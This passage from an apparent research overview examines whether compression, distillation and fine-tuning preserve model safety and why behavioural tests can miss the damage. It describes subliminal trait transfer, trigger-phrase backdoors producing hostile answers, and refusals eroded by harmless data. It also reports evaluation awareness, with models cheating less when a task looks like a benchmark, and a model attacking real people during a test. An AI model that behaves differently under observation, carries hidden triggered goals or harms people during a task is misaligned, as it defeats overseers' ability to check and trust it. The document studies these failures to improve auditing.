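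*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied harsher compression, which rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench, a broad safety test, from 50.3 to 62.6. The best existing compression method lowered it to 57.5, undoing about 40% of that gain, while average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell by only 2.7 points.

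Their remedy changes what the compression procedure tries to preserve by giving extra weight to the words on which the fine-tuned model and its less safe predecessor disagree most. This raised the safety score to 60.1, recovering half of the loss, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer choosing between the two methods by how well the model predicts text would therefore have picked the less safe one. In Qwen2 7B, however, the remedy recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

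### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire unwanted traits from text its teacher wrote, even when a developer has read and filtered that text and found it clean.

Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were plain number lists, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the data mentioned no animals. They called this effect subliminal learning.

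The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. The preference did not pass from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a Qwen student.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its answers about numbers depend on a + b and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Making the teacher prefer owls raises b by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. If a student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match that number output, ordinary training raises both weights by ½. The student's preference for owls therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did. In a different base model, the number output might not depend on the weight that controls the owl preference, and then the preference would not carry over.

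The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out, a student trained to match those outputs first moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with Δ is

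Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So a small first step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the prompts are about. The argument doesn't say how far the student moves, or what happens after many large steps.

### What carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its activations in a certain direction on every prompt, including prompts about numbers. Researchers can produce a similar shift by adding that direction to the activations directly, which is called steering. Blank and colleagues found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

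They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Resetting the trained student's activations along the direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well the animal's direction could steer the original model and how often the student came to favour that animal. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. Neither steering nor training on the numbers had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

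The account leaves part of the preference unexplained, and other researchers dispute some of it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students of a steered teacher imitated the steering direction but students of a prompted teacher did not.

The effect also seems to depend on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues saw it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained all the weights in three models, the preference did not transfer. Developers who train all the weights may therefore be at less risk, but tests of animal preferences in three small models are weak evidence for this.

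### Finding a trait that nobody named

Madl tested whether a developer who knows which word to worry about can keep a student model from learning its teacher's preference for that word by removing it from the training. The teachers favoured a particular name, such as a company's, and the students learned from the teachers' next-word probabilities with that name left out. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because they learned the preference through the probabilities of related words. Unlike the owl preference, this one also passed between models that started from different weights, so using a different base model isn't a complete defence.

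This kind of leak is easy to find afterwards, because a scan of the student's word probabilities shows that one name has become far more likely. Madl had less success detecting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, because there was no single suspicious word for a scan to find. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though Madl had removed words of agreement and correction from the training, and four different audits failed to detect it in two model families.

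All of these checks are easier for someone who already suspects a particular trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works without such a suspicion. The developer uses the same teacher model to generate several datasets on different tasks, such as code and arithmetic, and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. Each copy's weights change in ways that suit its own task, but a trait that the teacher passes on through all its output should change every copy by about the same amount. The method therefore looks for the direction in which the copies changed most consistently.

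It does this by dividing the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets. Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, while coding skill moves them by 5 units with a standard deviation of 5. The average change is mostly coding skill. After dividing by the variance, the trait scores 1 / 0.01 = 100 and coding skill scores 5 / 25 = 0.2. The developer can then amplify the highest-scoring direction in the model and check its outputs for new topics. In Egan and colleagues' experiments, models began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

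The idea is promising, but the evidence so far covers animal preferences, which are simple and easy to recognise. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and it can miss traits that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others do. An engineer might exaggerate a slight tendency to give worse advice to certain people and still not notice what had changed.

### When the distilled model is then compressed

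Developers often compress a model after distilling it, and may audit it between the two steps. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested whether this order matters. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to prefer pandas using number sequences, then compressed it to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4. For comparison, they trained models on ordinary text about pandas and stopped when the preference was about equally strong. The table gives the models' average probability of naming the panda as their favourite animal.

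| Version | Control models | Trained on numbers | Trained on text about pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17% | 54% | 51% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 17% | 64% | 51% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18% | 29% | 52% |

The two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size, but one method strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within small groups of weights, without changing the size of any error, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. The size of the changes to the weights is therefore a poor predictor of how compression affects a trait like this.

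At 8 bits the preference hardly changed. The experiment covers one trait in one model with two training runs, so the exact figures may not generalise. It is still a good reason to audit the weights that users will get, especially since an engineer who had tested only the openly taught preference, which stayed stable, would have concluded that compression was harmless.

### Two ways to distil the same base model

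Distillation can also destroy abilities that the base model had. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B produced by two pipelines. DeepSeek's pipeline trained the models on text written by its reasoning model R1. The other, called IDA, came from the developer Cogito.

The largest difference was in adversarial robustness, which is tested by giving a model simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with wording altered to mislead it. R1 distillation cut the score from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 in the worse case. IDA reduced robustness moderately in the Llama model and improved it in the Qwen model.

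Deniz and colleagues blame the way R1-style students learn. These students copy the teacher's text but are never corrected on their own, which may make them overconfident and sensitive to small changes in wording. On 50 misleading prompts, the R1 students' activations bore little resemblance to the base model's (average cosine similarity below 0.1), while the IDA students' were closer (0.83 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen). But the pipelines also used different teachers and data, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse.

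The score of 2.6 is far below chance. Most of these tasks have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score at least 33. The student probably failed to give a usable answer in many cases, perhaps because it had learned to write long chains of reasoning instead of a single label. That would still be a serious problem for a company whose software expects a label, but it would be much easier to fix than a model that is easy to fool.

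### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. The rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. It still rose from 0% to 59.6% in a Llama model that had first received extra safety training on about 10,000 additional refusals.

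The ordinary test scores moved too, but by very different amounts.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers | MMLU accuracy | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama, all weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
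| Qwen, all weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% | 86.6% |

The most dramatic figure comes from the Llama model that lost 14 points on MMLU, a drop that ordinary testing would catch and no competent developer would accept. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying. It lost about 3 points on MMLU and gained 2.5 on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and many developers would accept those scores. But it gave unsafe answers seven times as often as the original.

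Guo and colleagues argue that the model can still distinguish harmful requests after this training but no longer uses the distinction to refuse them. The best evidence is how easily refusals come back. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 harmless examples. Starting each answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, without changing the model's weights. The damage is therefore easy to repair once someone notices it.

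### Studies that find little damage

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily. They used LoRA to train four models for real tasks, chose the settings that gave the best accuracy instead, and asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions. Training on school mathematics raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 68%, while the share of its answers that were harmful rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training on science questions raised accuracy from 48% to 74%, and the harmful share fell to 3.6%.

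After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but the grading confused a loss of ability with a loss of safety. Models trained this way had learned to answer with a single letter, even when someone asked for help with a crime. The language model that graded the answers labelled many of these letters unsafe, although such a useless answer does no harm.

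The choice of test also mattered. After the mathematics training, the Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. A developer who used only one set could have reported in good faith that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on the set.

These findings are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who saw much less damage from LoRA than from training all the weights. With 100 examples, LoRA left unsafe answers below 5% in four of six models, though in the worst case the rate rose from 0% to 24.5%. Whether harmless fine-tuning removes refusals depends on the model, the data, the training method and the length of training. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, found that Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers only 3% of the time after LoRA training on clean Alpaca data. When 5% of the examples were malicious, the rate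 was 40%. A developer with a large dataset may not know that it contains such examples.

Tan and colleagues also show that compression can repair some of this damage. Their method adjusts the rounding so that the model's activations on harmful requests are easier to distinguish from those on ordinary ones. Across five mixtures of clean and malicious data, it cut the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Compression can therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on what engineers design it to preserve.

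A developer can't extrapolate a model's final safety from a check partway through training and has to test the finished model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights had moved towards those of a deliberately harmful model. During the first and fastest part of this movement, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1 while the weights were moving more slowly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with safety usually getting worse in the first one or two passes through the data and recovering later.

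### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cause a change few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including praise for AI enslaving humanity. The original model never answered this way. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

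The model still refused most harmful requests, so a standard refusal test would have shown only a small change. Reading the training data would not have revealed the model's hostility either. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on those examples did not become hostile.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Someone who asked the right questions without the phrase could have concluded that the model was fine.

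Emergent misalignment can also spread through distillation. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model trained on insecure code write number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Student models trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure outside the laboratory was an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

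OpenAI explained in early May that its offline tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it has since said was the wrong decision.

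An A/B test is run on real users, but it can only detect effects on recorded outcomes. OpenAI recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so part of the harm showed up as a benefit. To detect the harm itself, OpenAI would have had to follow users for longer and find out what they did with the advice.

### Known tests and unknown traits

In most of these cases, one more existing measurement would have caught the problem. Sending harmful requests to the finished model reveals the lost refusals that Kadadekar and Guo and colleagues found. The robustness tests that Deniz and colleagues ran were public. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and could have tested for it by having users in test conversations propose bad plans and counting how often the model praised them. Prentice's remedy, adding more information to S, works well for such cases if the added information covers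 the property that matters. Among the 121 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, scores for protecting private data were almost unrelated to most other safety and security scores, so a developer who cares about privacy has to test it directly.

Before Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, nobody had a good reason to ask a model trained on code what it would do as ruler of the world. Developers can now add such questions to their standard tests, at least to detect versions without a trigger. Subliminal learning is harder to test for because the trait could be almost anything. A developer who suspects a love of owls can quickly check for it, but the surrogacy condition can also fail because of a trait nobody thought to test for.

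For traits like that, choosing a different modification may help more than running another test. Compression to 8 bits changed very little in Kadadekar's experiments and in those of Masud and Shefa. Using a teacher with a different base model prevents much of the subliminal transfer, though Madl's results show that some remains. A developer may still need a 4-bit model distilled from a close relative, but matching scores are weaker evidence about that model than about an 8-bit copy of the original.

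## Measurements that developers optimise or models recognise

After changing a model, developers often keep adjusting the new version until its scores match the original's, which makes the match weaker evidence that the change preserved what matters. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

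### Picking the best of fifty versions

The simplest form of the law requires only that someone choose between options using a noisy score. Suppose an engineer compresses a model 50 times, using a different calibration sample each time, and keeps the version with the best exam score. Singh found that the sample alone can change which compression method looks better. Suppose also that the true changes in accuracy average −2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The exam has 1,000 questions, so chance typically shifts each score by about 1.2 points.

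If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will typically be about 3 points above the average, so the winning version seems to have gained 1 point. But only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from differences in true accuracy, since 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 1.2²) = 0.2. That version's true accuracy is then about 0.6 points above the average, which means it has lost about 1.4 points.

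New questions of the same kind would reveal this, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over, but they would miss damage to anything the exam never measures.

### Optimising a score that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this second problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward given to an AI agent depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can require reducing another. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

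In an invented example, a model has 100 units of capacity to divide between exam skill (x) and resistance to persistent users (y). Its value to the developer is ln x + ln y, but training rewards only x.

| Exam skill (x) | Resistance (y) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The value falls without limit as y approaches zero, while x can barely increase further. This depends on the assumed trade-off between x and y and on the formula for value. If the model had plenty of spare capacity, x could improve without reducing y. If the value were √x + √y, it would fall from 14.1 to 10 and no further, and if it were x + y, it wouldn't fall at all.

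Capacity is probably scarce in a model that has just lost three quarters of its bits. But a developer who tunes it to recover two points on an exam stops long before the limit the theorem describes. The theorem is therefore a reason to suspect some loss in whatever the exam leaves out, but we can't use it to estimate how large the loss is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by letting the reward refer to every attribute or by updating the reward as the optimisation proceeds.

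Giving slight credit for the wrong thing can also make a reward fail badly. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a very long wait. Suppose the wait is 1,000 steps and the flawed reward gives M/20 for every step at the intermediate goal. Staying there yields about 50 times as much reward per step as finishing, so the agent never finishes.

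In 2024 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a more reassuring result about proxies that correlate with the true goal under an agent's original policy. If the agent's behaviour stays close to that policy, a large enough gain on such a proxy guarantees a gain on the true goal. This supports the common practice of penalising drift from the original model during fine-tuning.

### What a match is worth after tuning

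Suppose a developer thinks compression is equally likely to have damaged a model's general ability or left it intact. Suppose also that, on a test the developer has not tuned for, intact versions match the original model's score 90% of the time and damaged ones 20% of the time. A match then raises the chance that the model is intact from 50% to 82%. If the developer instead tunes every version until its score matches, damaged versions match as often as intact ones, and the chance stays at 50%.

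Tuning can also repair real damage, but only a held-out test, one that played no part in the tuning, can distinguish a repair from a higher score without real improvement. Records of past modifications can't do this if the developer didn't tune those modifications to the test, because the new one isn't exchangeable with them.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A test can become a target without anyone intending it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a reported fault in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the set and recommended that other developers do the same.

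OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description.

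The other reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Being able to reproduce the original fix also helps a model pass a faulty test, because the fix contains the name the test expects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

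This kind of contamination doesn't automatically invalidate a comparison between a model and its compressed copy, because both come from training on the same answers. But it makes matching scores harder to interpret, because compression might preserve memorised fixes while weakening the ability to write new ones. Fine-tuning on public code might similarly hide a loss of skill by adding more memorised fixes.

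### Drug companies choose their endpoints too

Medicine arguably has the same problem. Drug companies select compounds that do well in laboratory tests, and they prefer endpoints on which they expect to succeed. Biosimilar makers go further and adjust their cells and production process until the product's attributes match the original's.

The reply is partly right, but the biosimilar maker is tuning the structure of the protein itself, which largely determines how the drug acts. Once a drug's main trial begins, the molecule also stays fixed and is tested on new patients, whereas a model developer can keep adjusting billions of weights in whatever direction raises a test score.

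In medicine, companies could once change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data, so lawmakers and medical journals began to require them to register that outcome in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when registration had become the norm. Better standard care may explain some of the fall, but a change that large suggests that earlier researchers had often chosen outcomes to suit their results.

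A developer could similarly register the tests, the margins and the maximum number of versions before compressing a model. Someone outside the team could keep a held-out test and run it once, on the final version. OpenAI recommends privately written tests because unpublished answers are less likely to end up in training data.

But held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries 50 versions on a secret test and keeps the best has the same problem as in the first example, even without seeing any of the questions. Replacing tests regularly helps, but a replacement may not stay useful for long. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which it recommended as the successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though much of that may be real progress. Frequent replacement also makes it harder to validate any test as a surrogate,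 because a new test starts with no record of how its scores relate to what happens in use.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a molecule, a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and its input often makes the test obvious. Much simpler software can also detect a test and change its behaviour. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

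The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures, including that in 96% of episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

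A model can consider whether it is being tested and then behave exactly as it otherwise would. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), an overview of research on models' internal workings, notes that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently. Anthropic has tried to measure the change in behaviour. Its audit of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to search the model's internal activity for a belief that the situation was a test. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge connected this belief to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

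These figures come from the model's system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic said that the effects on the behaviour of an earlier model, Sonnet 5, had so far been modest.

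A small experiment suggests that they may no longer be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with extra safeguards against misuse.

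| Share of attempts with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Anyone comparing the two versions on a task labelled as a benchmark would have found twice the improvement. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

### Tests that make models look worse

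Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

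*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Giving the correct objective and giving an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. What a model thinks a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

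Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it is being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. This is a sensible check for unrealistic tests, but the report warns that a model's silence doesn't show that it is unaware. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down than they used to. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

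Making tests more realistic helps prevent models from recognising them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated research tasks that four earlier models could barely distinguish from real use. It is not yet known whether newer models would be better at telling the same tasks from real use.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what behavioural tests can establish about models like these. Two models are normatively indistinguishable if they follow different norms but produce the same distribution of test results. The theorem makes three assumptions:

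1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of possible conversations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a cue that is correlated with testing.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested conversation but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, an evaluator who tests only those conversations cannot tell which of the two models they have. At each step of a tested conversation, any given response is as likely from one model as from the other. The same is therefore true of any set of results, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

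The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that any released model behaves this way, or that a model whose behaviour depends on a cue intends to deceive anyone. Tests are still useful because they can find faults and show how a model behaves under the tested conditions. Knowing how a model was made can make the third assumption less plausible. For example, it would be surprising if ordinary rounding left a model's behaviour identical in every test and made it dangerous everywhere else.

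### Which premise fails

For each version of a model, let G be its safety score in tests minus its score on the same scale in real use. Then T = S − G, and switching versions gives

ΔT = ΔS − ΔG.

If the test scores match, any increase in the gap between test and use equals the fall in performance in use (ΔT = −ΔG). Suppose both versions refuse 95% of dangerous requests in tests, but in use the reference model refuses 93% and the modified model only 80%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the refusal rate in use has fallen by 13 points.

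Premise 1 can hold perfectly here, because S has the same distribution in both versions. Premise 2, the surrogacy condition, fails because the same test result predicts different conduct for each version. If both versions had a gap of 15 points, the comparison between them would be sound, although both would be less safe than their scores suggest. Running both versions on the same requests, or having specialists question them, doesn't solve the problem if the models recognise those sessions as tests too.

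Some modifications could directly change the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which defines a similar quantity, discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness. The paper proposes restricting safety claims when there is evidence that models behave differently in tests and in use. A certificate of equivalence should therefore state the test conditions as well as the outcomes.

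### Differences that require no recognition

The same failure can occur in a model that does not recognise that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent that has learned to follow guardrails passes the tests as easily as one that has learned to avoid lava, then fails when the guardrails are missing.

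Any systematic difference between tests and use can have this effect. Refusal tests often consist of short, correctly spelled requests in English, while users ramble, misspell words and write in other languages. The invented model that refused plainly worded requests but often complied with rephrased ones could do so without detecting that it was being tested. Drug tests can miss problems in the same way. If heat or shaking made the protein in Eprex clump together, carefully stored laboratory samples would not have shown the clumping.

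Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that covers both kinds of failure. Let V be the total variation distance between a model's responses in tests and in use, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two settings. Let I be the information that the model's input carries about which setting it is in, measured in natural units. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose the only cue in the input identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time. I is then about 0.005, so no kind of response can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. Making tests more realistic reduces I and tightens this bound. But a long task gives a model many more cues than a single question. Even a bound of 10 points is far too loose for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

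## What finite tests can prove, and what other evidence adds

Santos-Grueiro proved that an evaluator can't tell two models apart if they differ only in untested conversations. But for much simpler machines, a finite set of tests can prove that two machines respond alike to all of the infinitely many possible input sequences. The proof depends on a limit on how complicated the tested machine can be, and a comparable limit is hard to find for language models.

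### Testing a turnstile

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. Its response to an input and its next state depend only on that input and its current state. A turnstile, for example, starts locked, and pushing it then does nothing. A coin unlocks it, and extra coins have no effect. The next push lets one person through and locks it again.

Suppose an engineer has the design for this turnstile and wants to know whether a finished unit matches it. The engineer can't open the unit but can restart it before each test. In the 1970s Tsun Chow and M. P. Vasilevskii independently showed how to choose a finite set of tests that settles the question, as long as the unit has no more than a stated number of states. Their procedure, the W-method, takes two things from the design:

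- Input sequences that reach every state. Doing nothing reaches the locked state, and inserting a coin reaches the unlocked one.
- Input sequences that tell any two states apart. A push does this, since it opens only an unlocked turnstile.

The engineer takes the unit to each state, tries each input there, and then pushes to see which state it is in now. If the unit has at most two states, the first three tests in this table are enough.

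| Test | Correct unit | Faulty unit |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Stays shut both times | Stays shut both times |
| Coin, coin, push | Opens | Opens |
| Coin, push, push | Opens, then stays shut | Opens, then stays shut |
| Coin, push, coin, push | Opens both times | Opens, then stays shut |

A push has different results before and after the first coin, so the unit must have been in a different state each time. It has only these two states. The tests try both inputs in each state and identify the state that follows. The engineer can then predict the unit's response to any sequence of inputs, however long, without trying it.

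The faulty unit has a third state: after the first customer it jams, then takes coins without unlocking. It passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. An engineer who allowed for one extra state would have caught the fault, because the W-method then tries every sequence of two inputs from each state before the final push. That takes six tests, including the one this unit fails.

### Combination locks

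The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed for. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) gives this number as on the order of n² × k^(e+1) for a design with n states and k inputs, and a unit with up to e extra states. With 10 states and 5 inputs, that is about 500 tests if there are no extra states and 1.6 million if there may be five. Newer methods often need fewer tests, but none improves on this in the worst case.

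Edward Moore's combination lock example from the 1950s shows why. Suppose the design is a door that never opens, but someone has built the actual unit to open with a secret six-digit code. The design has one state. The unit needs six, to track how many digits of the code someone has entered correctly. With five extra states and ten possible inputs, the formula gives 1² × 10⁶, or a million tests, which is also the number of possible codes. The tests have to cover every code, because a door whose code they leave out will pass them all.

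If a machine can have any number of states, no finite set of tests can prove that it follows its design. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that every such set has a longest test, and a machine can follow the design for that many inputs and then deviate from it.

The models that wrote insecure code only after a trigger phrase are like the door with a secret code. If the trigger phrase is five tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model uses 100,000 different tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases.

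### Assumptions about where faults can hide

A fault domain is the set of possible faulty machines that a set of tests is guaranteed to catch. The W-method's original fault domain contains every machine with up to a certain number of states. It is awkward to assume that real software stays within such a limit, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states.

Vaandrager and Melse assume instead that every state of the actual machine lies within a few inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. One of their examples models how a FreeBSD server handles internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. Researchers already knew that the W-method with two extra states catches every faulty version with up to 57 states. Vaandrager and Melse's proof implies that the same tests also catch faulty versions with as many as 9,309 states, if each state is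 within two inputs of one the tester knows how to reach.

That is a much stronger guarantee with no extra testing, but some rival methods don't provide it. For a turnstile, one of them produces five tests that catch every faulty unit with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty five-state unit that passes all five tests, even though each of its states is at most one input away from a familiar one. The W-method's six tests would have caught it.

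Testers can also run fewer tests by assuming that some inputs don't matter. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes a toy coffee machine for which assuming that the tea and espresso buttons are never needed to reach a new state cuts the number of tests from 112 to 12. But a tester who can't see inside the machine can't check that assumption.

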